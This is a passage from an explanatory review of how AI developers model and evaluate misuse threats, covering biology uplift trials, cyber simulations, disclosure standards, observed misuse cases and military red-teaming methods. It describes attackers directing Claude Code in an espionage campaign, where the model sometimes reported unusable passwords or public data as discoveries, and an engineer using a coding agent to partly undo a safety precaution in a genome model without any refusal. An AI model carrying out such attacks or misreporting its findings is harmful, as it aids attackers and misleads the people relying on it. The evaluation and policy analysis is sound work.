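*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial whose results the virologists had misjudged. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

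The participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory for eight weeks, working alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

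Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures favoured AI. It helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance. The range also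 includes 2, so a developer whose threshold was a doubling of success could not tell from the trial whether these models had reached it.

The trial also left out much of the attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to avoid detection. Even the nine people who finished showed only that they could do separate tasks under these conditions.

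*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. (This Zhang is not the James Zhang of the taxonomy.) The team, mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer coding task each, with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

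The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. That figure seems to be an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

#### Why the results differ

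Both studies used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so the models don't explain much of the difference. The small number of successes in the laboratory doesn't explain much of it either, because the confidence interval has an upper limit of 2.62, which makes a true ratio of 3.4 unlikely.

A better explanation is that the computer study mostly tested what people knew or could find out, while most people in the laboratory failed for other reasons. As in the invoice fraud example, help with a step adds little if people already tend to succeed at it. With eight weeks to search, most people may find the right information without AI.

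Suppose one novice in ten can find the right procedure in an afternoon, eight in ten can find it in eight weeks, and one in twelve of those who find it can carry it out. Now suppose AI lets everyone find the procedure immediately. On a written test lasting an afternoon, the number of correct answers rises tenfold. In an eight-week laboratory trial, the completion rate rises only from 6.7% to 8.3%, which is about one extra person in a group of 77. These figures are invented, but they show that a large gain in knowledge can barely change laboratory results.

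One result in the computer study supports the idea that much of AI's advantage came from finding information. For a long virology problem, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, so they didn't have to find it. Those with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%. The evidence is not strong, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

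The laboratory participants' own opinions are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Getting the right information was sometimes hard too, though. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. A model's good score on general biology questions would not have predicted its errors on this task.

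The participants' experience with AI also differed. Some in the computer study had tested AI models or written prompts before, whereas those in the laboratory trial received a four-hour introduction. Of the laboratory participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, so more practice might not have changed much. But their trial probably still underestimates what an attacker skilled at using AI could do.

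Novices in the computer study did not get the most out of the models either. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. An evaluator who tested only the model would have overestimated what these people could do with it, but an attacker who simply copied the model's answers might have done better than the novices did.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. It also recommends separate results for different kinds of user, including insiders, who can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. Doing all this would be expensive, but a developer can at least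 decide in advance which of the five most limits an attacker. Otherwise, the developer can choose whichever study suits it, citing the laboratory trial to justify releasing a model or the computer study to raise an alarm.

### Comparing a new model with an existing one

Both studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Reflection instead judges Beam against other open models. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means Beam does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable models people can already download.

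Beam received this rating despite scoring 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models and nearly twice the expert reference score of 31%. Four of the other models scored at least 60%, so an attacker who could not get Beam would lose little by using one of them.

Reflection applied the same principle in a trial with 20 people, using the open model Kimi K3 as the comparison. A trial of that size can detect only a very large difference. For example, if each group had ten people, three successes in one group and one in the other could easily be due to chance.

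The comparison assumes that attackers already have Kimi K3 and can use it about as well as Beam. The first assumption is safe because Kimi K3 is an open model, but the second is less certain, even if the two models score the same. Reflection says that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power of many models in its class. An attacker with $500 could make three or four times as many attempts with Beam as with one of those models, and a test that gives every model the same number of attempts would miss this advantage.

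The comparison also takes the risk from existing models as given. That is reasonable when a company is deciding whether its own release would increase the risk, but it does not establish that the present level is acceptable, and small increases can compound. If five successive releases each make attacks 10% more likely to succeed than the last, every developer can report a modest increase, but the total increase is 61%. Adding a third group with only a search engine would measure the total increase, but it would make the trial more expensive.

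### A simulated network without defenders

Cyber evaluators can test much more of an attack than biology evaluators can, because they can build a computer network and have a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute does this with a simulated network attack of 32 steps. Being good at one step is not enough to complete the attack, so the simulation tests some of the dependence between steps that separate hacking puzzles miss.

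But the simulation has no active defenders, and a real company's security team may notice the intruder and shut it out. Suppose a model can complete all 32 steps when nobody interferes. If defenders had a 2% chance of stopping it at each step, it would complete the attack 52% of the time (0.98³²), and if they had a 5% chance, 19% of the time.

The calculation is only a rough guide. Some steps are much easier to detect than others, and an attacker who gets thrown out may come back. A model also has no reason to avoid detection in a test that doesn't penalise it for being detected, so its behaviour there may not show how well it could hide. Evaluators could ask a penetration tester to read the record of the attack and mark each action that would probably have raised an alarm. If there are only a few, and the model could have avoided them, the lack of defenders in the test matters less.

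How much defenders matter in a test depends partly on the victim in the threat model. A small clinic may have nobody watching its network, so a test without defenders could be fairly realistic. For a large hospital with a security team, the same test would overstate the danger. If an evaluator reports only the number of steps completed, readers can't tell which of these organisations the result applies to.

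The number of steps a model completes can also mislead, because the harm done need not be proportional to it. A model that completes 24 of 32 steps may have done no damage if the harm comes at the end. But if the attacker is a skilled group that can do the remaining eight steps itself, the model may already have saved it most of the work. Evaluators should therefore report where the model stopped and whether the attacker in the threat model could have continued from there.

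### Attackers in Anthropic's thresholds

A developer also has to decide what it must do in response to a test result. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, and what counts as reaching each one depends partly on how the attacker is described. In April 2026, the lower level concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, and the upper level concerned both novel weapons and attackers such as expert-backed teams.

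The lower description is easy to turn into a trial, since a developer can recruit science students and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Anthropic ran trials with novices for Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model.

The upper level is much harder to test. A realistic trial would need several teams of experts, some with the model and some without, working for months on something new. Developers rely more here on expert red-teaming, which has the weaknesses already described. James Zhang reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was described in Anthropic's exercises as a "force multiplier" for research but as unable to produce truly novel insights.

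Whether such a model reaches the upper level, and so could require stricter safeguards, depends on how the threshold is worded. A force multiplier could give an expert team substantial help, which might be enough to meet a threshold about helping such teams. But it would fall well short of replacing a world-leading specialist, the test Anthropic adopted in version 3.3 of the policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that it could not confidently rule out the upper level for Opus 4.6, and that doing so "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Part of the reason is that developers have mostly ruled out dangerous abilities by showing that a model fails easy tests. If a model cannot answer basic troubleshooting questions, it probably cannot guide an expert team. Developers cannot make that argument about a model that passes, but passing does not prove that the model is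 dangerous. All 13 open models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference score on the pathogen test, so developers can no longer use that test to rule out much.

### What developers should disclose

Readers can judge a test only if they know which attacker and harm the developer had in mind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a company should publish about its chemical and biological benchmarks when it reports on a new model. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a reviewer gives a company's report full, half or no marks for each one that applies.

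Three of the criteria connect the test to the threat model:

1. The report should identify the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI abilities that would help. For full marks, it must also explain why the test is a suitable measure of those abilities and mention any major limitations.
2. It should give the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and state whether the developer chose them before running the test.
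3. It should include a sample question and answer, and say whether they are typical.

The second criterion is probably the most useful, because a developer who sees the score first can find a reason to call it reassuring. In the standard's example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. The 60% figure comes from the score of science undergraduates. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the ability, since answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a laboratory, so the developer would then have to test further.

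Other criteria cover choices that also depend on the threat model. Companies should describe the people who provided the human comparison, explain how they were recruited, and list the safeguards that were active during the test. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about their meaning. Readers would reasonably trust the conclusions less if staff had only two days.

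The standard grades only how well a company reports its test, so a company could carefully describe a novice attacker, test a step that novices find easy, and still get full marks. This is deliberate, because a reader who has the details can spot the mismatch. However, the criteria do not require the company to explain why it chose that attacker, which may be what a reader most needs to know.

The standard lets companies black out details of a sample question that are too dangerous to publish. Its own example hides the pathogen and the procedure but keeps the structure of the question and its difficulty relative to the others. A company that has to withhold more loses no marks for doing so if it gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body in its report.

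This is a sensible compromise, but a statement that someone has seen the details is much weaker than a chance for outsiders to challenge them. Companies can reduce the problem by withholding only what would help an attacker. The participants' education, the time they had, the comparison group's tools and the pass mark would rarely help anyone build a weapon. A ranked list of bottlenecks might, because it could show an attacker which problems to solve first. If a company withheld that list, the public would know whom it tested and for how long, but not whether the task tested the right bottleneck. The independent body should check this in particular, and would need both an operator and a scientist to do so.

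## Revising the model with evidence of real misuse

A developer can test only some of a threat model's predictions before release. Once the AI model is in use, the developer can compare the predictions with what people actually do.

Different investigators see different parts of an attack. In the invoice fraud example, the AI developer can find accounts that ask for forged emails but can't see whether a clerk paid. An incident responder working for the victim can find the email that deceived the clerk but may not know that a model wrote it. Police who arrest the gang can seize phones and question the people who lent it their bank accounts, so they have the best chance of learning what limited the thefts. However, their findings may come out years later, by which time attackers have moved on to newer models.

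Shared intelligence lets investigators combine evidence from different sources. If the accounts show that gangs now use the model mainly to recruit people with bank accounts, and the police confirm that recruitment is rising, the developer should stop treating 25 laundered payments a year as a fixed limit.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the evidence about malicious use into three kinds:

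- **Plausibility:** can the model do this at all? Red-teaming usually provides the answer.
- **Performance:** how well, reliably and cheaply can the model do it, compared with existing tools? Researchers use benchmarks, experiments and estimates of attackers' costs.
- **Observed use:** do people use the model for this in practice? The evidence comes from developers' monitoring, journalists and other outside investigators, and databases of incidents.

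One success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible, but repeated failures can't rule it out, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked. Showing that a misuse is plausible also does little to establish how dangerous it is. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the exercise did not compare the chatbots with a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots gave any uplift.

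Performance tests can compare how well an attack works with and without AI, but they can't show that anyone will attempt it. In one field experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI-written ones only slightly less often than the human-written ones. Someone could therefore use AI to fake public opinion, but the experiment doesn't show whether anyone does.

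Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the application, actor and frequency of observed use. Any of these can differ from what a threat model predicted. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. The analysts correctly expected misuse but misjudged the actor and the application.

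Observed use doesn't measure uplift, though. An attacker may use a model because it is convenient and do just as much damage as before.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed attacks on about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days tracing it and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

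The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results.

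Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned these claims soon after the report appeared. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attacker. Critics also pointed out that hackers had long automated much of this work with ordinary tools, and that few of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic itself says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It doesn't explain how it identified the group as Chinese or state-sponsored.

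The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but gave no formula. Volume is also a poor measure of importance, because a model can send thousands of requests that find nothing, while a few skilled people build the system that coordinates them. Even if those people did only a tenth of the work, the attack could have been impossible without them.

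The campaign is weak evidence about novices. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims, which a professional team can do more easily than a beginner. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out attacks of this kind.

The GTG-1002 case is a bigger problem for threat models that include only novices. The group presumably already knew how to hack well, but AI seems to have provided extra labour, which let a few people pursue many targets at once. A trial that measured whether beginners could complete a hacking task would have missed this. A better test for such a group would measure how many simultaneous attacks one skilled person can supervise.

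Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI, so even this unusually detailed case gives no figure for uplift.

### What the 2026 reports changed

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared GTG-1002 with other attackers. They used the ATT&CK catalogue to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, although the number of techniques it used, 30, was not exceptional. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

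GTG-1002 stood out for using AI agents to link its techniques into one operation. ATT&CK unsurprisingly has no category for that, since it is compiled from past attacks. An evaluator who counted techniques would have rated the group medium-risk.

Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This raises doubts about describing attackers mainly by their skill, as some developers do. But the score rates how worrying the misuse looks, and Guru and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Skill might matter much more for succeeding or for avoiding a ban.

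Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) supports the company's earlier prediction that less experienced groups would catch up. It describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a Russian espionage group that each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Outsiders can check some of this more easily than they could the 2025 report, because Anthropic published indicators of compromise for the Russian group and Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July.

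Other cases went beyond the cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction that developers had mostly planned for. Anthropic found six that involved conventional weapons. In one, a cell in Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members already had the hardware and relevant expertise, and they used Claude in place of software engineers. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

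A threat model centred on people who lack knowledge of weapons would have missed this cell, which was short of programming skills. In response, Anthropic created evaluations for conventional weapons development and new filters to block such requests.

The users in the biological cases also didn't fit the usual picture of a novice. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* reports that one user wanted help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*, the users included working scientists, some possibly state-supported, and Anthropic could not always tell whether their research was legitimate.

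Anthropic aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices, because its tests suggested that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It now restricts a wider range of biological questions on its newest models. The five cases fit that change, but they don't show that most biological misuse comes from experts. Anthropic says the cases aren't typical. It chose the most notable ones, so it would probably have left out a beginner who gave up after one refusal.

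### Coding agents and biological tools

New technology can make a threat model wrong before anyone has misused that technology. Biosecurity researchers used to divide AI risks in two. Chatbots would "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge they lacked, while specialised biological models, trained on data such as protein structures or genomes, would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse. A chatbot developer could therefore concentrate on novices.

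In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (GovAI, 2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that this division is breaking down. A coding agent can operate a biological model for someone who doesn't know how, and it lets an expert test many more designs. It may also help people modify these models or build new ones.

Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tried the second of these over a weekend in March 2026. With Claude Code, she repeated an experiment that partly undid a safety precaution in Evo 2, a publicly available model of genomes. The work cost about $760 and Claude never refused. The original experiment had taken Black, a biologist, several weeks.

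The comparison exaggerates the agent's contribution, because Lukosiute could use published code that did not exist when Black did his work. Her modified model was clearly better on its training data, but its improvement on new data was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues also think the result adds little danger, since other public models already perform better. This was one trial by one person, with no comparison group, and Lukosiute knew far more about AI than most people do.

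Even so, it exposes a weakness in attacker profiles such as James Zhang's, in which only attackers in the top tiers of AI skill can alter a model's weights. A coding agent can supply some of that skill. An evaluator who fixes the attacker's AI skill in advance may therefore rule out an ability that the model under test would provide.

If writing the software becomes easy, an attacker's bottleneck may also shift to getting suitable data or making something physical. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while producing its training data cost about $12 billion. They think data could be a strong bottleneck for harmful biological models too, but are unsure how far this holds across different problems. They recommend controls on dangerous new datasets and screening of DNA orders. They also want developers of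 coding agents to test whether their models can modify or build biological tools, which asking a chatbot questions about virology would not reveal.

### What observed misuse leaves out

Developers can monitor only their own services. The Yemeni cell had built simulation software that worked without Claude, and a Chinese group developing software for electronic warfare ran another AI model on its own network. Anthropic knew about this work only because both groups also used Claude. Someone who relies entirely on a downloaded model leaves no record with any developer. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director warned Congress about open models that companies train on the outputs of more advanced ones, because they can acquire the advanced models' abilities without their safeguards.

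A developer's records can identify the wrong person when an attacker uses a stolen access key. For example, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Attackers also mislead themselves and their employers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. The operators asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, whether or not they had been involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. An investigator who trusted their internal reports would have overestimated what the operation achieved. OpenAI looked for confirmation elsewhere and could not corroborate all the claims.

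The attackers developers catch probably differ from those they miss. Suppose 1,000 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and the developer catches half the novices but only a tenth of the experts. It finds 500 novices and 10 experts, so experts appear to be 2% of the attackers when they are 9%. If better monitoring later catches 40 of the experts, expert misuse will seem to have quadrupled even though only the monitoring has changed.

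This makes trends hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which could over-represent heavy Claude users. Collecting more data in the same way would not solve the problem, because it would still leave out the same kinds of cases.

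Rare catastrophes leave almost no record. If the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack were 1% a year, five years would pass without one about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If it were 0.1%, that figure would be 99.5%. Five years without an attack are therefore almost no help in distinguishing these two risks, even though one is ten times the other. Even if the chance were 45% a year, five years would pass without an attack about one time in 20.

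Developers can also learn about misuse from failed attempts. Goldstein and Sastry suggest following aviation and healthcare, whose incident databases include near misses as well as accidents. For misuse, a near miss might be a plot that the police stopped or one that a group abandoned. Developers would want to know at which step the plot failed and whether a better model would have got the group past it.

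### What developers tell one another

Attackers can move between AI services, so a developer may see only part of an operation. Frontier Model Forum set up a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that lets companies exchange such information confidentially. By June 2026, all six of its members had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, lists three categories of information:

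- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as abilities relevant to weapons or cyberattacks

The first two mostly concern attacks on AI systems. A case in which a fraudster simply asks for a persuasive email and gets one fits neither very well. The examples of threats include information about potential attackers, so members may share more than the definitions suggest. The Forum says members have exchanged material in all three categories, but it doesn't publish how many cases they discussed or whether any led a company to revise a threat model.

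The agreement is also separate from any duty to report to a government. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against confusing the three activities in its title. A company usually reports an incident to a regulator after the event, while incident response means containing the damage as it happens. Information sharing can start before an incident occurs.

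Competition law complicates the exchange because rivals must be careful about what they discuss. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export rules allow, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. That could help supply missing evidence about open models, although a developer can't share logs of models that people run on their own computers.

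Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders depend on the cases that companies choose to publish. The Forum could disclose more without naming an attacker or a technique. It could report how many threat models its members revised each year, and whether those models had been wrong about the attacker, the steps or the bottleneck.

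## How civilian evaluation differs from military planning

Armed forces described attackers and predicted their plans long before AI developers needed to, and much of their method is public. Evaluators can borrow parts of it, but other parts would mislead them because officers developed the method for fighting one enemy under one command.

### Intelligence preparation

*FM 34-130*, an older US Army manual, defines intelligence preparation of the battlefield as a continuous analysis of the enemy and the environment in a particular area. Its purpose is to help a commander use force where and when it matters most. The Army still used the method in the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), and the U.S. Marine Corps sets out the same four steps for its own staff. Suppose a battalion has to hold a town on a river:

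1. Define the operational environment. The staff decide which area and features matter: the river, a bridge in the town, a ford to the south and a road to the north.
2. Describe its effects on operations. After heavy rain, soldiers can wade across the ford but vehicles can't, so the enemy's tanks need a bridge.
3. Evaluate the enemy. The staff work out how this enemy usually fights, what it has at the moment and what it cannot do without. Here that includes a set of floating bridge sections.
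4. Determine the enemy's courses of action. The enemy could storm the bridge, wade the ford at night, or build its own bridge to the north and arrive behind the town.

*JP 2-01.3*, an older manual for all the US armed services, divides the fourth step into several parts. Staff identify the enemy's likely objectives, list all the courses of action open to it, then evaluate and rank them. If time is short, they normally work out at least the most likely and most dangerous courses. In the example, the enemy will most likely storm the bridge, because that is quick and the enemy has done it before. The northern crossing is the most dangerous course. The commander might put most of the battalion at the bridge and keep a reserve for the north.

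Each enemy course of action is also a prediction that scouts can check. The staff collect the information that would distinguish one enemy plan from another. For example, trucks carrying bridge sections up the northern road would suggest the dangerous course, so the staff send someone to watch that road.

### Wargames and red teams

Staff then test their plan in a wargame, working through each action, the enemy's reaction and their response. An intelligence officer usually plays the enemy and tries to win. Staff might find, for example, that the reserve needs two hours to reach the northern crossing while the enemy needs only one, and the commander can then move the reserve.

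A wargame is only useful if the enemy player is free to do damage. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that cost about $250 million, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and his missiles and small boats sank 16 warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted his next moves, and he gave up the role in protest. The organisers argued that they had other things to test with the assembled troops, which is a fair reason to restart. But an exercise in which the enemy may not repeat a successful move cannot show that the plan would survive that move. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its testers found a way around a bottleneck and the developer ruled that route out of scope.

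In US joint doctrine, a red cell plays the enemy, while a red team independent of the staff challenges the staff's plans and assumptions, including their picture of the enemy. British usage is similar. The UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, gives the defence ministry's definition of red teaming as independently applying structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone make a better decision.

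The UK Ministry of Defence wrote its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2010), now in a third edition, for civilians as well as soldiers. The first part is for anyone who solves problems or makes decisions, and the second is for organisations considering a formal red team. The ministry also has an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which advises the defence secretary independently of the normal chain of advice, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post.

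An AI developer's red team is usually what the military would call a red cell, a group that plays the attacker, in this case by trying to get dangerous help from the AI model. Its members take the threat model as given. A military red team would question the threat model itself, for example by asking why it assumes a lone novice or what would change the developer's mind about the bottleneck.

### Where the methods part

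| | Military planning | Civilian misuse evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Usually a known force with a commander | An unknown number of people, most of whom have never attacked anyone |
| Information | Reconnaissance, intercepted messages, informants | Published research, court records, consultants, the developer's own logs |
| Decision | Where and how to fight | Whether to release a model, and with which safeguards |
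| Object of analysis | The enemy's whole plan | The difference a model makes to the plan |
| Operators | Write the plan and answer for it | Usually advise the people who write the threat model |
| Checks | Colleagues with security clearances, and eventually the enemy | Outsiders, as far as the developer publishes its work |

A civilian team can use military planning formats without having the intelligence that military planners rely on. RAND's 2023 exercise, for example, used operation plans but no classified information. Unlike the commander in the river example, who can send scouts to the northern road, a civilian evaluator can't send anyone to find out whether violent groups are trying to hire chemists.

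A military commander can move the reserve during the battle and will learn within days whether the staff were right. A company that has released a model's weights can't take them back and may wait years for evidence about rare attacks. The company also earns money from the release, while most of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people.

Military operators have more authority than the consultants AI developers hire. An officer who thinks the enemy cannot supply a northern attack can change the plan, but a fraud investigator who thinks laundering is the real limit on fraud can usually only advise the developer to test for it. The developer could give operators the right to approve the final scenarios, which would take little effort.

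#### One enemy or many

The most harmful assumption in a civilian threat model is that there is a single opponent. If one enemy has a 0.1% chance of choosing a strange plan, a commander can reasonably ignore it unless the consequences would be extreme. But if 10,000 people each have that chance, about ten will choose the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is less than one in 10,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Different attackers also pursue different plans at the same time, so blocking the most common plan leaves the others open.

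The most likely and the most dangerous courses can both be the wrong ones to test. Consider the criminal group from the hospital example, again with invented figures:

| Course of action | Chance of success without the model | With it | Weeks of hospital closure if it succeeds | Expected weeks the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the records | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Lock the records and destroy the backups | 0.05 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.04 |
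| Break into a supplier that serves many hospitals | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.38 |

A planner judging what the group can do today would probably call the first course the most likely and the second the most dangerous, and drop the third as beyond the group's ability. But the model adds about ten times as much expected harm to the third as to either of the others. Evaluators who borrow the military ranking should add a category for the course that the model changes most. They should also ask whether the model could make a course feasible before they discard it.

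#### Opponents who choose badly

Military staff normally screen an enemy's possible courses of action by asking whether each would achieve the enemy's aim, whether the enemy has the means, and whether it would accept the risk. This works best against an opponent who reasons well. In December 1944, Allied intelligence officers expected the German field marshal Gerd von Rundstedt to conserve his reserves, as a prudent commander would. But Hitler made the decision himself and sent the reserves through the Ardennes in an attack that his generals thought too ambitious. The attack failed, but it caused tens of thousands of Allied casualties.

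American military doctrine makes some allowance for poor enemy choices by expecting staff to consider "wildcard" courses of action, which an enemy might adopt out of ignorance, desperation or audacity. In AI misuse, however, poor choices may be common, because many attackers are inexperienced and nobody supervises them. Some will use a model's help on a hopeless plan, and others may attempt something that evaluators didn't test because a professional would reject it.

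### What evaluators can borrow

Writing out several courses of action makes a team state what it expects before it sees the evidence. A developer could list the signs of each course in the hospital table, as the battalion's staff did with the bridge sections. Accounts that ask a model to analyse one medical supplier's software would suggest the third course, while requests for help wording a ransom note would fit all three and do little to distinguish them. The developer could then monitor for the signs that do distinguish the courses, and would know which part of the threat model to revise when it found them.

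Military attention to logistics is also useful in civilian evaluation. Military planners who ignored fuel would overrate enemy plans, and the evaluators in the invoice fraud example made the same error when they forgot laundering. An operator can often estimate these logistical limits from how many people the group trusts, how long a purchase takes, and how many payments the group can move.

Wargaming could improve on the usual capability test, which leaves out how attackers and developers respond to each other. In a wargame, if the model refuses a request, the attacker might reword it, and the developer might then close the account. The attacker could open another account or switch to an open model, losing a day or a month depending on how good the alternative is. Playing these turns would give an estimate of how long a safeguard delays an attacker, which is more useful than the share of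 requests the model refuses. The estimate would still depend on how well the players understood real attackers, and the players would need the freedom to choose their own tactics, which Van Riper lost during the Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise.

A separate challenge team costs little compared with an uplift trial. It needs access to the threat model and the right to report to whoever decides on the release. It also needs members who don't all share one view, as Team B showed.

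### A fixed attacker for nuclear sites

Nuclear power plants are a middle case between armies and AI companies. Civilians own and guard many of them, but the government decides which attacker they must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this attacker the design basis threat.

The commission's public rule describes a group of well-trained, dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and may have help from an employee. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, can split into teams and use several entrances, and may use vehicle bombs on land or water. The rule also covers cyberattacks. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. Plant guards must defend against mock attackers in exercises that the commission oversees, normally every three years.

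The rule requires plant owners to protect only against attackers that a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop. They don't have to protect against attacks by a foreign government or other "enemy of the United States", because the commission leaves that to the armed forces.

That last principle is open to abuse. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office examined how the commission had strengthened its attacker profile after the September 2001 attacks. The commission's staff had proposed including certain weapons, but the commission left some of them out after the industry objected. The auditors concluded that this made the commission appear to base the threat on what the industry found feasible to defend against. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, since every addition to the attacker profile could delay a product.

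A fixed attacker would be useful for AI because every company would test against the same one. Zhang's survey of twelve developers found only one that specified the attacker's skill, time and budget together, so the developers' results are hard to compare. A regulator could publish a few reference profiles and keep the sensitive details confidential, as the nuclear commission does.

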